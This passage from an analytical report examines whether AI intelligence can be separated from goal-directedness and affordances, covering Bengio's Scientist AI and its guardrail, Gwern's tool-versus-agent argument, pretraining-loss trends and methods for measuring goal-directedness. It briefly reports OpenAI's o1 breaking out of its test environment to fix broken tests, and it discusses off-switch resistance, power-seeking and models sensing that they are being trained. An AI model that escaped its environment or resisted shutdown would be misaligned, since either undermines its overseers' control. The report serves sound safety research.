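The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that use the predictor as a component. It also doesn't cover interactions between several predictors or someone rigging the data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result "not an absolute guarantee".

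These exclusions include most of the harms other than power-seeking. People could also hand important decisions to a predictor because it is honest and usually right.

Removing an AI's goals also removes its reasons to refuse misuse. LawZero writes that the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer" but no saint either, because the predictor doesn't care about moral principles, so it has no reluctance to answer a question about toxins. Any protection comes from the guardrail, which works by limiting affordances. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest allowing only questions in the factual form and barring questions about what an agent would do, since "What would an expert chemist do in my position?" is a request for instructions.

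The theorem doesn't isolate goal-directedness either. Its definition of a dangerous predictor assumes a guardrail that can withhold answers. The theorem doesn't establish how safe the same predictor would be if someone connected it to tools and removed the guardrail.

### Are the pillars independent?

The three pillars affect each other, but the critique *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* overstates this when it argues that enough intelligence can lead to the other two "trivially".

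Greater intelligence can increase a system's affordances even if nobody gives the system a new tool. A bathroom scale and a brilliant economic forecaster both output numbers, but governments may change policy because of the forecaster's numbers. Fornasiere and colleagues are right that a system with no affordances can't affect the world, but nobody would build one, because nobody could read its answers.

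Removing goal-directedness from a predictor doesn't remove it from every system that contains the predictor, because scaffolding can add it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could put a Scientist AI in the kind of planning loop that Tallinn raised with Karnofsky.

It is less clear whether a system can be intelligent without having goals. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio acknowledges that goals and understanding are not separate in people, and he treats their complete separation in a machine as something to investigate. The one-pillar claim depends on this separation being possible, at least if the pillar removed is goal-directedness and the resulting system is meant to be useful.

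### What the pillars combine

The three pillars are much broader than the attributes in this report. The table shows which pillar each attribute seems to belong to and what the Scientist AI design does to it. Some placements are judgement calls.

| Attribute | Pillar | In the predictor | In the deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | goal-directedness | absent, if training works | the guardrail's goal of avoiding harm, plus any goal in the scaffolding |
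| Scope of goals | goal-directedness | no goals to have a scope | depends on the scaffolding |
| Coherence | goal-directedness | no goals to keep consistent | depends on the scaffolding |
| Planning | intelligence | predicts where plans lead | can choose between plans if the scaffolding does |
| Situational awareness | all three | predicts the effects of its own answers | at least as much |
| Memory | intelligence | none between questions | scaffolding can supply past questions |
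| Affordances | affordances | outputs probabilities | whatever tools people add |
| Autonomy | none | answers only when asked | depends on who approves its actions |

Bengio and colleagues mention a short planning horizon as a way to reduce danger, alongside narrower knowledge and fewer actions, but planning horizon is not one of their three pillars. A system can have all three pillars and still be safe in a given situation. The system in the off-switch example had all three, but it complied if its goal ended that day. All three may be necessary for it to resist, but a developer can prevent the resistance by shortening the horizon, which is a much smaller change than removing a pillar.

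Situational awareness is the most awkward case. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called it a "confluence" of all three pillars and wrote that the Scientist AI would have none. But the 2026 predictor has to forecast what its own answers would cause, so it has at least that part of situational awareness. It would also be able to predict that disabling an off switch keeps a system running. Because the design relies on the predictor having no goal that this would serve, it is all the more important that training leaves it without goals.

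### Is this the right definition of goal-directedness?

Under the 2025 definition, an image classifier becomes goal-directed if its developers count errors on one class as twice as bad as errors on another. Hospitals might well want this in a program that looks for tumours, since a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. But the program's preference concerns only its own errors, so it gives the program no reason to resist being switched off. The definition therefore covers far more than the property that makes agents seek power.

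Whether a system meets the definition also depends on where one draws its boundary. Bengio and colleagues don't consider a pretrained language model goal-directed, yet they say that scaffolding can use it in a goal-directed way. Both judgements are reasonable in Abel and colleagues' terms because they concern different systems. The one-pillar claim is about danger in the world, so it has to apply to the whole deployed system, which includes a guardrail that has a goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail makes an agentic choice when it releases or withholds an answer, with the single goal of avoiding dangerous actions.

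The narrower property relevant to power-seeking is having a preference about what happens after an output and using it to choose that output. Consequence invariance matches this property more closely than the pillar does, because it concerns what an answer causes. But it governs training, and the finished network might still have such a preference.

### Putting the goals back

Critics have long said that an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent. When Wiblin raised this objection, Bengio replied that LawZero plans to turn its predictor into an agent. The predictor can estimate the probability that an action would achieve a user's goal without violating a safety goal, and a system can use these estimates to choose actions. Bengio thinks much the same mathematics will show that the resulting agent is safe.

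The obvious danger is that the part choosing actions finds ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Bengio proposes using one network for both jobs and training it not to pursue a goal too hard where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. This seems sensible, but it depends on the network detecting when its estimates are likely to be wrong. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover an agent built this way.

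An agent of this kind would have all three pillars, so its safety would come from honest predictions and goals that people can read, rather than from a missing attribute. This is a different claim from the claim that removing one attribute is enough, though it may be the more useful one, since most companies want agents.

### Other objections, and the evidence so far

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also points out that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if the people who specify the harms have anticipated this one or described harms broadly enough to include it.

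The critic also objects that a system can't learn causes from correlations unless it acts or makes causal assumptions. One reader replied that some assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes usually precede effects. Bengio gives a better answer in the interview. He says the system can learn from records of what people and other machines did and what followed. For example, a randomised drug trial is evidence of the drug's effects, whoever ran it. But existing records won't settle every question, and when they don't, someone has to run a new experiment.

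Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much as today's models, because it can use the same networks and raw text. Its mathematical guarantees require training from scratch. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but the guarantees would no longer hold because that model has already learned to imitate people.

There is very little experimental evidence yet. In late November 2026, LawZero's research list included one experimental paper, which didn't test the Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models while they processed a particular sentence, then asked the models to identify that sentence. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers also use it during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that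 it is being trained.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and adapt existing ones, then measure whether they become more honest without becoming less capable. These experiments could show whether contextualisation works. To test whether removing one attribute is enough, researchers would also have to give a predictor and an ordinary agent the same tools and similar abilities, and compare what they do without a guardrail.

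## Can a system be highly intelligent without the other attributes?

The Scientist AI is supposed to understand the world extremely well without preferring any outcome. People who doubt that such a system can succeed make three different claims, and often slide from one to another:

- Separation is impossible. A system that becomes intelligent enough will have goals, whether or not anybody wanted it to.
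- Separation costs performance. A system without goals or the freedom to act can be intelligent, but less so than an agent built with the same resources.
- Nobody will pay for separation. Companies will build agents even if the loss of performance is small, because customers prefer them.

If leaving out one of the other attributes only makes a highly intelligent system perform somewhat worse, a law or a subsidy could still make the system worthwhile to build, but neither would help if such a system is impossible. Some attributes are also much easier to separate from intelligence than others.

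### Does training have to select for agency?

Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that a system develops only if its training selects for them, so greater intelligence doesn't bring them automatically. The human visual system, for example, does very sophisticated processing but isn't particularly goal-directed in itself. To humans, understanding the world seems closely linked to changing it because evolution selected our ancestors for acting well.

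Ngo finds support in Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long before any robot could fold a towel. By analogy, an AI that does scientific research might be easier to build than one with goals and desires, which are deep-rooted in people. I find this only mildly persuasive. The paradox is a good reason not to judge what is hard for a machine by what is hard for us, but some goals are very easy to build in. Programmers gave chess engines the goal of winning without needing any insight into human desire.

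The selection argument also implies that training will produce agency if it rewards agency, as Ngo acknowledges. In an open-ended environment, a system does better if it considers the long-term effects of its actions, and competition with other systems rewards flexible plans. A system that learns mainly by answering questions is under less pressure to develop agency, even if developers train it with reinforcement learning.

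*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues instead that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at hard tasks, so Ngo's argument also leads us to expect some initiative from it. The two views differ on a system that becomes equally capable through prediction alone. If that system also started breaking out of test environments, it would count against Ngo's argument.

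### Dividing an agent into four parts

One way to divide up an agent is into goals, implementation capacity (the ability to act), situational awareness and planning capacity. When someone makes a cup of tea, the tea is their goal, their hands let them act, they know where the kettle is, and they can work out that they should go downstairs and switch it on. Situational awareness here includes knowledge of the surroundings, such as where the kettle is, as well as a system's knowledge of itself.

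Among people, these attributes often come from different sources. A company has a goal, to make money for its shareholders, but can't think. Its board of directors plans on its behalf, employees tell the board what is going on, and the company signs the contracts. A doctor who treats a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is what the patient would have wanted.

These arrangements work, but every director and doctor still has goals of their own, which is one reason the law gives directors a duty to the company. The examples therefore show only that a planner can set its own goals aside, and the Scientist AI requires more than that. A better example is a homeowner who works out how a burglar would get into the house. The homeowner can plan the burglary quite well without wanting to commit it, because a planning procedure can take any goal as its input.

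A coding agent of 2026 already has these attributes partly separated. The user supplies a goal as text and the scaffolding supplies the tools, so a developer can change either in minutes. Planning and situational awareness are in the same network, and there is no comparably easy way to remove one and keep the other. The network may also have learned goals in training that a new instruction doesn't erase.

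Dividing an agent also has disadvantages. The part that observes lacks information about which details the plan will depend on, so it may leave out an important one. Parts that developers train together can learn what to pass on to each other, and may outperform parts that developers build separately and connect later. But separate parts are easier to inspect, test and replace. A hospital might accept slightly less accurate diagnoses from a system whose reasoning its doctors can check.

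### Planning and strategy as parts of intelligence

Chai and Railton write that solving a problem requires both understanding the goal and finding the plans and sub-goals that lead to it. If intelligence includes solving problems, then a highly intelligent system that can't plan is close to a contradiction.

Something similar holds for knowledge of power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system that outperforms the best people at military, business and political strategy can accurately model power in the real world. This is hard to deny, because a great strategist has to understand who can do what to whom.

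So the claim that high intelligence can't be separated from these attributes is true only for systems that are good at certain tasks. A system could be a superb chemist or number theorist without knowing anything about generals or its own off switch. Neither argument applies to goals, because a system that is good at strategy could understand exactly how a coup would succeed without wanting one.

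### Gwern's argument about learning

The best-known argument that agents will outperform other systems is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which the writer Gwern published in 2016. It has one part about economics and one about learning.

Gwern's argument about learning starts from the fact that some observations are far more informative than others. Suppose a chemist wants to know, to within one degree, at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees a material melts. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows only whether it melted. A chemist who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten tests, because halving 1,000 degrees ten times leaves less than one. With randomly chosen temperatures, it would take around 2,000 tests on average to narrow the range that far. Gwern cites theoretical results in which a learner that chooses its examples likewise needs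 exponentially fewer of them.

Existing data can also have large gaps. Experts avoid catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few of them. A system that learns only from these records may therefore behave bizarrely when something unusual happens. Gwern points out that such a system might be safe in the sense that it isn't an agent, but still be dangerous because it is stupid outside routine use.

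This is a good argument for letting a system choose what to look at, but a much weaker one for giving it goals. The chemist's rule of testing the middle fits in a few lines of code, and following it doesn't require a preference for one melting point over another. A system that only gives advice could recommend each test and leave the heating to a person.

Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choices about which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and which experiments to run. Language models already choose what to focus on, so all of them count as somewhat agentic by this standard. Most of these choices have no direct effect outside the computer, and a network that picks its own training examples is much less agentic than one that runs a company.

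The essay's strongest example is AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. Pursuing a goal clearly produced more skill than prediction did, but the goal was only to win at Go and didn't extend to anything outside the game.

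Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas a company has to train a real one on a budget. Gwern concedes that systems with more choices to make are harder to build, can need much more computing power and sometimes need more data. The proof doesn't establish how large the agent's advantage is, and for some tasks the advantage could be zero.

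A common reply is that most of an AI's intelligence comes from training a very large network to predict a fixed body of data, and that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the network to use what it has already learned. On this view, agents would still be useful, but they would get most of their intelligence from a predictor.

### How much recent progress came from prediction?

The pretraining loss figures that the leading companies published in late 2026 allow a rough test of this reply. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it reflects what a model gained from prediction and excludes what it gained afterwards.

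Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with evidence that a lot also happens after that training. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities.

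| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at prediction, but o3 scored 22 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than either, but it didn't have o3's reinforcement learning for reasoning and scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though their losses were almost the same.

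Other data from those years point the same way. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at roughly that time. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check the answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

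Then, in 2026, prediction itself began to improve much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 took about fifteen months at the old rate and takes about two at the new one. So reinforcement learning does not account for all recent progress.

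The most careful attempt to measure how much of models' progress comes from better prediction covers models whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52 percent, 95 percent interval 35 to 75) came from something other than better prediction.

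This gives a rough idea of how much separation would slow progress. Suppose a developer had decided in 2025 to improve only its pretraining. If the two sources of progress simply add up, its models would have gained about 6.4 points a year instead of 13.3. After two years, they would have been about a year behind.

That estimate could be too low or too high. All 19 models had already been trained to reason, so the estimate doesn't include the capability a model would lose without any reinforcement learning. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that this loss is large. But much of what happens after pretraining may not make a model more agentic in any worrying way. Developers also use that stage to make models more honest and helpful, and a model can score higher just by having more time to think. Ivanov is also unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models.

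None of these figures separates reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as building a piece of software, from reinforcement learning on short problems with a checkable answer. This distinction is central to Ngo's argument because long tasks reward planning and persistence in a changing environment, while a short problem can reward little besides good thinking. If most of the gain came from short problems, a developer could keep it and still leave out much of the agency. To find out, someone would have to train copies of the same network, one on each kind of task, with equal computing power and compare the results.

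### Did strong mathematics need goals and tools?

Mathematics is a good test because a system can do it without affecting anything outside a computer. Pachocki reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This fits the view that the predictor supplies most of the intelligence, as well as Ngo's guess that machines would find difficult intellectual work fairly easy.

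But the loss measures only the pretrained network. We can't infer from it how much of a mathematical system's ability comes from reinforcement learning, from tools such as proof checkers, or from scaffolding that lets it work for hours. A network that predicts well enough may be necessary for such results but not sufficient.

Even if reinforcement learning turns out to be essential, a system that proves theorems needs only a narrow kind of goal. It has to prefer proofs that work, and to plan, since a long proof has many intermediate steps. The task doesn't require it to have goals about what happens after the proof is finished, or to know that anyone could switch it off. As with AlphaGo, success at mathematics would be evidence that goal-directedness and planning help, but not that a wide scope of goals does.

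Forecasting is even closer to what pretraining rewards. An election forecaster needs recent news, so a search tool and some skill at choosing what to search for should help. A preference about who wins would only make its forecasts less accurate.

### Will anyone pay for less agency?

The economic part of Gwern's essay relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time and the AI does everything else, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets faster.

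People may also stop adding anything to what a computer can do alone. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Some products are useful only if they are autonomous. Chai and Railton observe that driverless cars could never work as taxis if passengers had to specify every action, and that the cars have to avoid accidents without time to consult anyone. People also tried to turn language models into agents. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and was trying to make it autonomous.

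A good planner may add to the pressure to let AI systems act as agents. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks an AI for the best way to reach a goal can also use the AI to pursue it, so the best plan may well be to let the AI carry it out. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes language models as a stock of planning ability that future agents can draw on. The essay, written before agents arrived, suggests speeding up work on them so that they come before that stock gets too large.

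*AGI isn't just a technology* finds it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. But it is too strong to say that nobody will give up usefulness for safety, since the IBM developers described earlier already accepted less useful products to reduce their agents' risks. Gwern also allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

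Commercial pressure is stronger for some attributes than for others. Trading firms run some of the most autonomous programs in use, but they tightly limit what those programs can do. A taxi company wants a car that drives itself, but gains nothing if the car also has goals about the state of the roads in thirty years. Customers pay for autonomy, tools and plans that work. A wide scope of goals is valuable mainly in jobs like running a business, so it may be the dangerous attribute that developers can leave out with the least commercial loss, if they can tell whether a system has it.

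Rules can also make it easier or harder to separate intelligence from the other attributes. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below certain limits until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that Anthropic worries, among other things, that companies would then try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. They still think the limit would do more good than harm, but would like it combined with other measures. Without such measures, the limit would leave companies to compete on reinforcement learning, which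 is more likely than pretraining to give a model goals.

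## How can one attribute be measured apart from the others?

Pretraining loss isolates one source of ability, but most tests of agents count the tasks a finished system completes, which mixes several sources together. Boddy and Joseph (2025) argue in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* that these benchmarks conflate intelligence with agency.

Suppose a coding agent fixes 60 bugs out of 100. It may have lacked the skill for the other 40, given up after one failed attempt, had no permission to install a library it needed, or lost track of the request halfway through. Its developers could raise the score by improving the model, allowing it more time or adding a tool, and no one could tell from the new score which they had done. A measure of a single attribute has to change when that attribute changes and stay roughly the same when the others change.

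### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness. A system scores highly if assuming that it pursues some goal predicts its behaviour much better than assuming that it acts at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a possible goal, written as a utility function, and the decisions that might serve it.
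2. For each level of success that a system could have at this goal, work out the most random way of behaving that achieves exactly that level. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system except its goal and its level of success.
3. Find which of these ways of behaving best predicts what the system does, and subtract how well pure chance predicts it.

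For a single decision with *n* available actions, the score is the average of log *q* − log(1/*n*), where *q* is the probability that the best prediction gave to the action the system took.

Take a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it with probability *p*. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of *p*. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits is

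1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A mouse that goes towards the cheese half the time scores 0. One that does so 90 percent of the time scores 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 ≈ 0.53 bits, and one that always does scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the mouse in their example, which succeeds 80 percent of the time, scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10 percent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because usually avoiding cheese is equally good evidence that cheese matters to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and reaches 10 bits for ten two-way choices. The score therefore measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, so comparing scores from problems of different sizes can mislead.

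They tested the measure on an agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. As they made its moves more random, its score fell towards zero. Its score for the rewarded goal also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the agent still behaved optimally. More behaviours would have reached the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

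When a system's goal is unknown, researchers can search a set of possible utility functions and take the highest score. This brings back the problem of the brick, because if the set includes utility functions over the system's own actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. Researchers therefore have to specify outcomes other than the actions, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would reveal little. But if a system pursues something the researchers didn't include, its score will be misleadingly low.

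The measure also can't distinguish goals that lead to the same behaviour in the situations tested. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" would fit the behaviour equally well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also argues that behavioural measures work poorly for vague goals, uncertainty and settings with several agents. The experiments so far have been tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation may be impractical for large, realistic environments.

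### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 60 percent of the time. It would score about 0.03 bits however hungry it was. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect of skill. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

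(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

The achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its skills. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average, the model's skills would allow 19 cm, and it builds one of 18 cm. The model has gained 3 of the possible 4 cm over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skills it has.

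The tests used a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically around 10 percent of the block's height.

- In Information Gathering, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which meant measuring them first.
- In Cognitive Effort, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
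- Plan and Execute added the work of building those towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and one status update in five came with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks as well.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the skills behind these tasks one at a time, such as estimating a single block's height or building towers to order. They then simulated how well a model with those skills would do. For the first task, the simulation added the model's typical estimation errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights.

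Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in spring 2025. None appeared fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

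Longer conversations can make language models perform worse, but length wasn't the main cause of these results. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task.

High performance did not always mean high goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models ranked fairly similarly on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a property of the model and not just of one task. Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what its skills allowed.

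The method depends on choosing the right sub-skills. A model that can measure and build but doesn't see how to combine the two gets a low score for what is really a lack of planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, though on three tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The researchers also excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, so the results may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

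A model may also score low because its developers trained it to finish quickly. Stopping after one measurement serves that goal, even if the towers turn out worse. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a high score mostly means that a model works hard for its user. But worries about power-seeking mainly concern goals that no user assigned.

### Reading attributes from a network's internals

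An agent may also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to separate such mistakes from a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares towards a goal, and trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The probe identified around 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position.

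About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This suggests many of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The figure probably overstates the effect, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid often lead towards the goal, so some moves would be right on the map by chance.

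Boddy and Joseph want to use probes to measure and adjust agency itself, which they divide into three dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences and ways of deciding are across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking people. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. The first resembles coherence and the second resembles autonomy. The third is close to what Everitt and colleagues tested when they let a model's half-built tower collapse and recorded whether the model started again.

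For each dimension, Boddy and Joseph propose an "agency slider":

1. Researchers train one probe to read the dimension from the network's activity while the model works through scenarios with several steps.
2. They train a second probe to find a direction in that activity which, when added to it, makes the model's behaviour more or less persistent, say.
3. An operator chooses a target between −1 and 1, and a controller adds more or less of that direction until the first probe reads the target value.

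A regulator could then set different limits for different uses. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have low preference rigidity and little independence but high persistence. Insurers could also charge more for agents with higher readings.

No experiment has tested any of this yet. Boddy and Joseph take the technique from Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and change what a chatbot represented about its user's age, gender, education and social status. It is not known whether persistence has a similarly simple representation, and the grid study gives some reason for doubt. Its probes could read the agent's map from a single layer of the network, but altering a single layer at the same points did not change the agent's moves. To change them, the researchers had to alter all the layers at once.

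The slider could also fail because its controller stops when the first probe shows the right value, even if the agent's behavior has barely changed. A convincing test would lower the persistence slider and check that the agent gives up sooner while its skill and the other two dimensions stay the same.

### Consistent preferences and inconsistent errors

Researchers have measured coherence in two very different ways, and the results seem to conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and checked whether the answers fitted a single ranking.

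One sign of incoherence is a cycle of preferences, of the kind a money pump exploits. Comparing three options in pairs can produce eight patterns of answers. Two are cycles, so coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1 percent in the largest models. They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and these functions predicted the choices of larger models better. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

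This is good evidence that large models give consistent answers to such questions. It is weaker evidence that they have goals, since a model could learn in training which answers people expect of an AI assistant and give them consistently without acting on them. The format also hides some kinds of incoherence. A model that always picks the first option would look indifferent once the researchers averaged over both orders. Because the model must answer "A" or "B", it also can't mark two options as incomparable, like the careers in law and writing discussed earlier.

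Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether a model's failures are systematic or random. They run the model many times on the same problem and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the model's average squared error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

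The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the attempts at each problem into a shorter and a longer half, the longer half was much more incoherent, although about as accurate. Length may not be the cause, though, since a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure.

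Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed the same or rose, though these results were noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

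Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Three things limit this conclusion. First, incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes less random. A model with an error of 0.5 and an incoherence of 0.4 has a variance of 0.2, while a better model with an error of 0.1 and an incoherence of 0.8 has a variance of only 0.08. Second, bias includes ordinary ignorance, since a model that has learned a false fact will repeat it every time. Third, the tasks had clear right answers that matched what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where training rewarded the wrong thing, which is the case that matters most for power-seeking.

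Both sets of results can be true. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked for a one-letter answer, while Hägele and colleagues found most incoherence in long sequences. An agent with very consistent preferences can still get very inconsistent results over many steps. If it had a fixed ranking of outcomes but a 1 percent chance at each step of going off course for good, it would stay on course through 200 steps only 13 percent of the time.

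The two papers differ more about the future. If agents get better at noticing and correcting their own errors, the scatter should shrink and their preferences would matter more. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its steps and try again.

Neither method measures how likely a system is to still value the same thing the next day, which is the kind of coherence that mattered in the off-switch example. To measure that, researchers would have to test one agent's preferences repeatedly over a long period of work.

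### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes their 50 percent time horizons, a metric introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). A model's horizon is the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. People often take it for a measure of autonomy or planning. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

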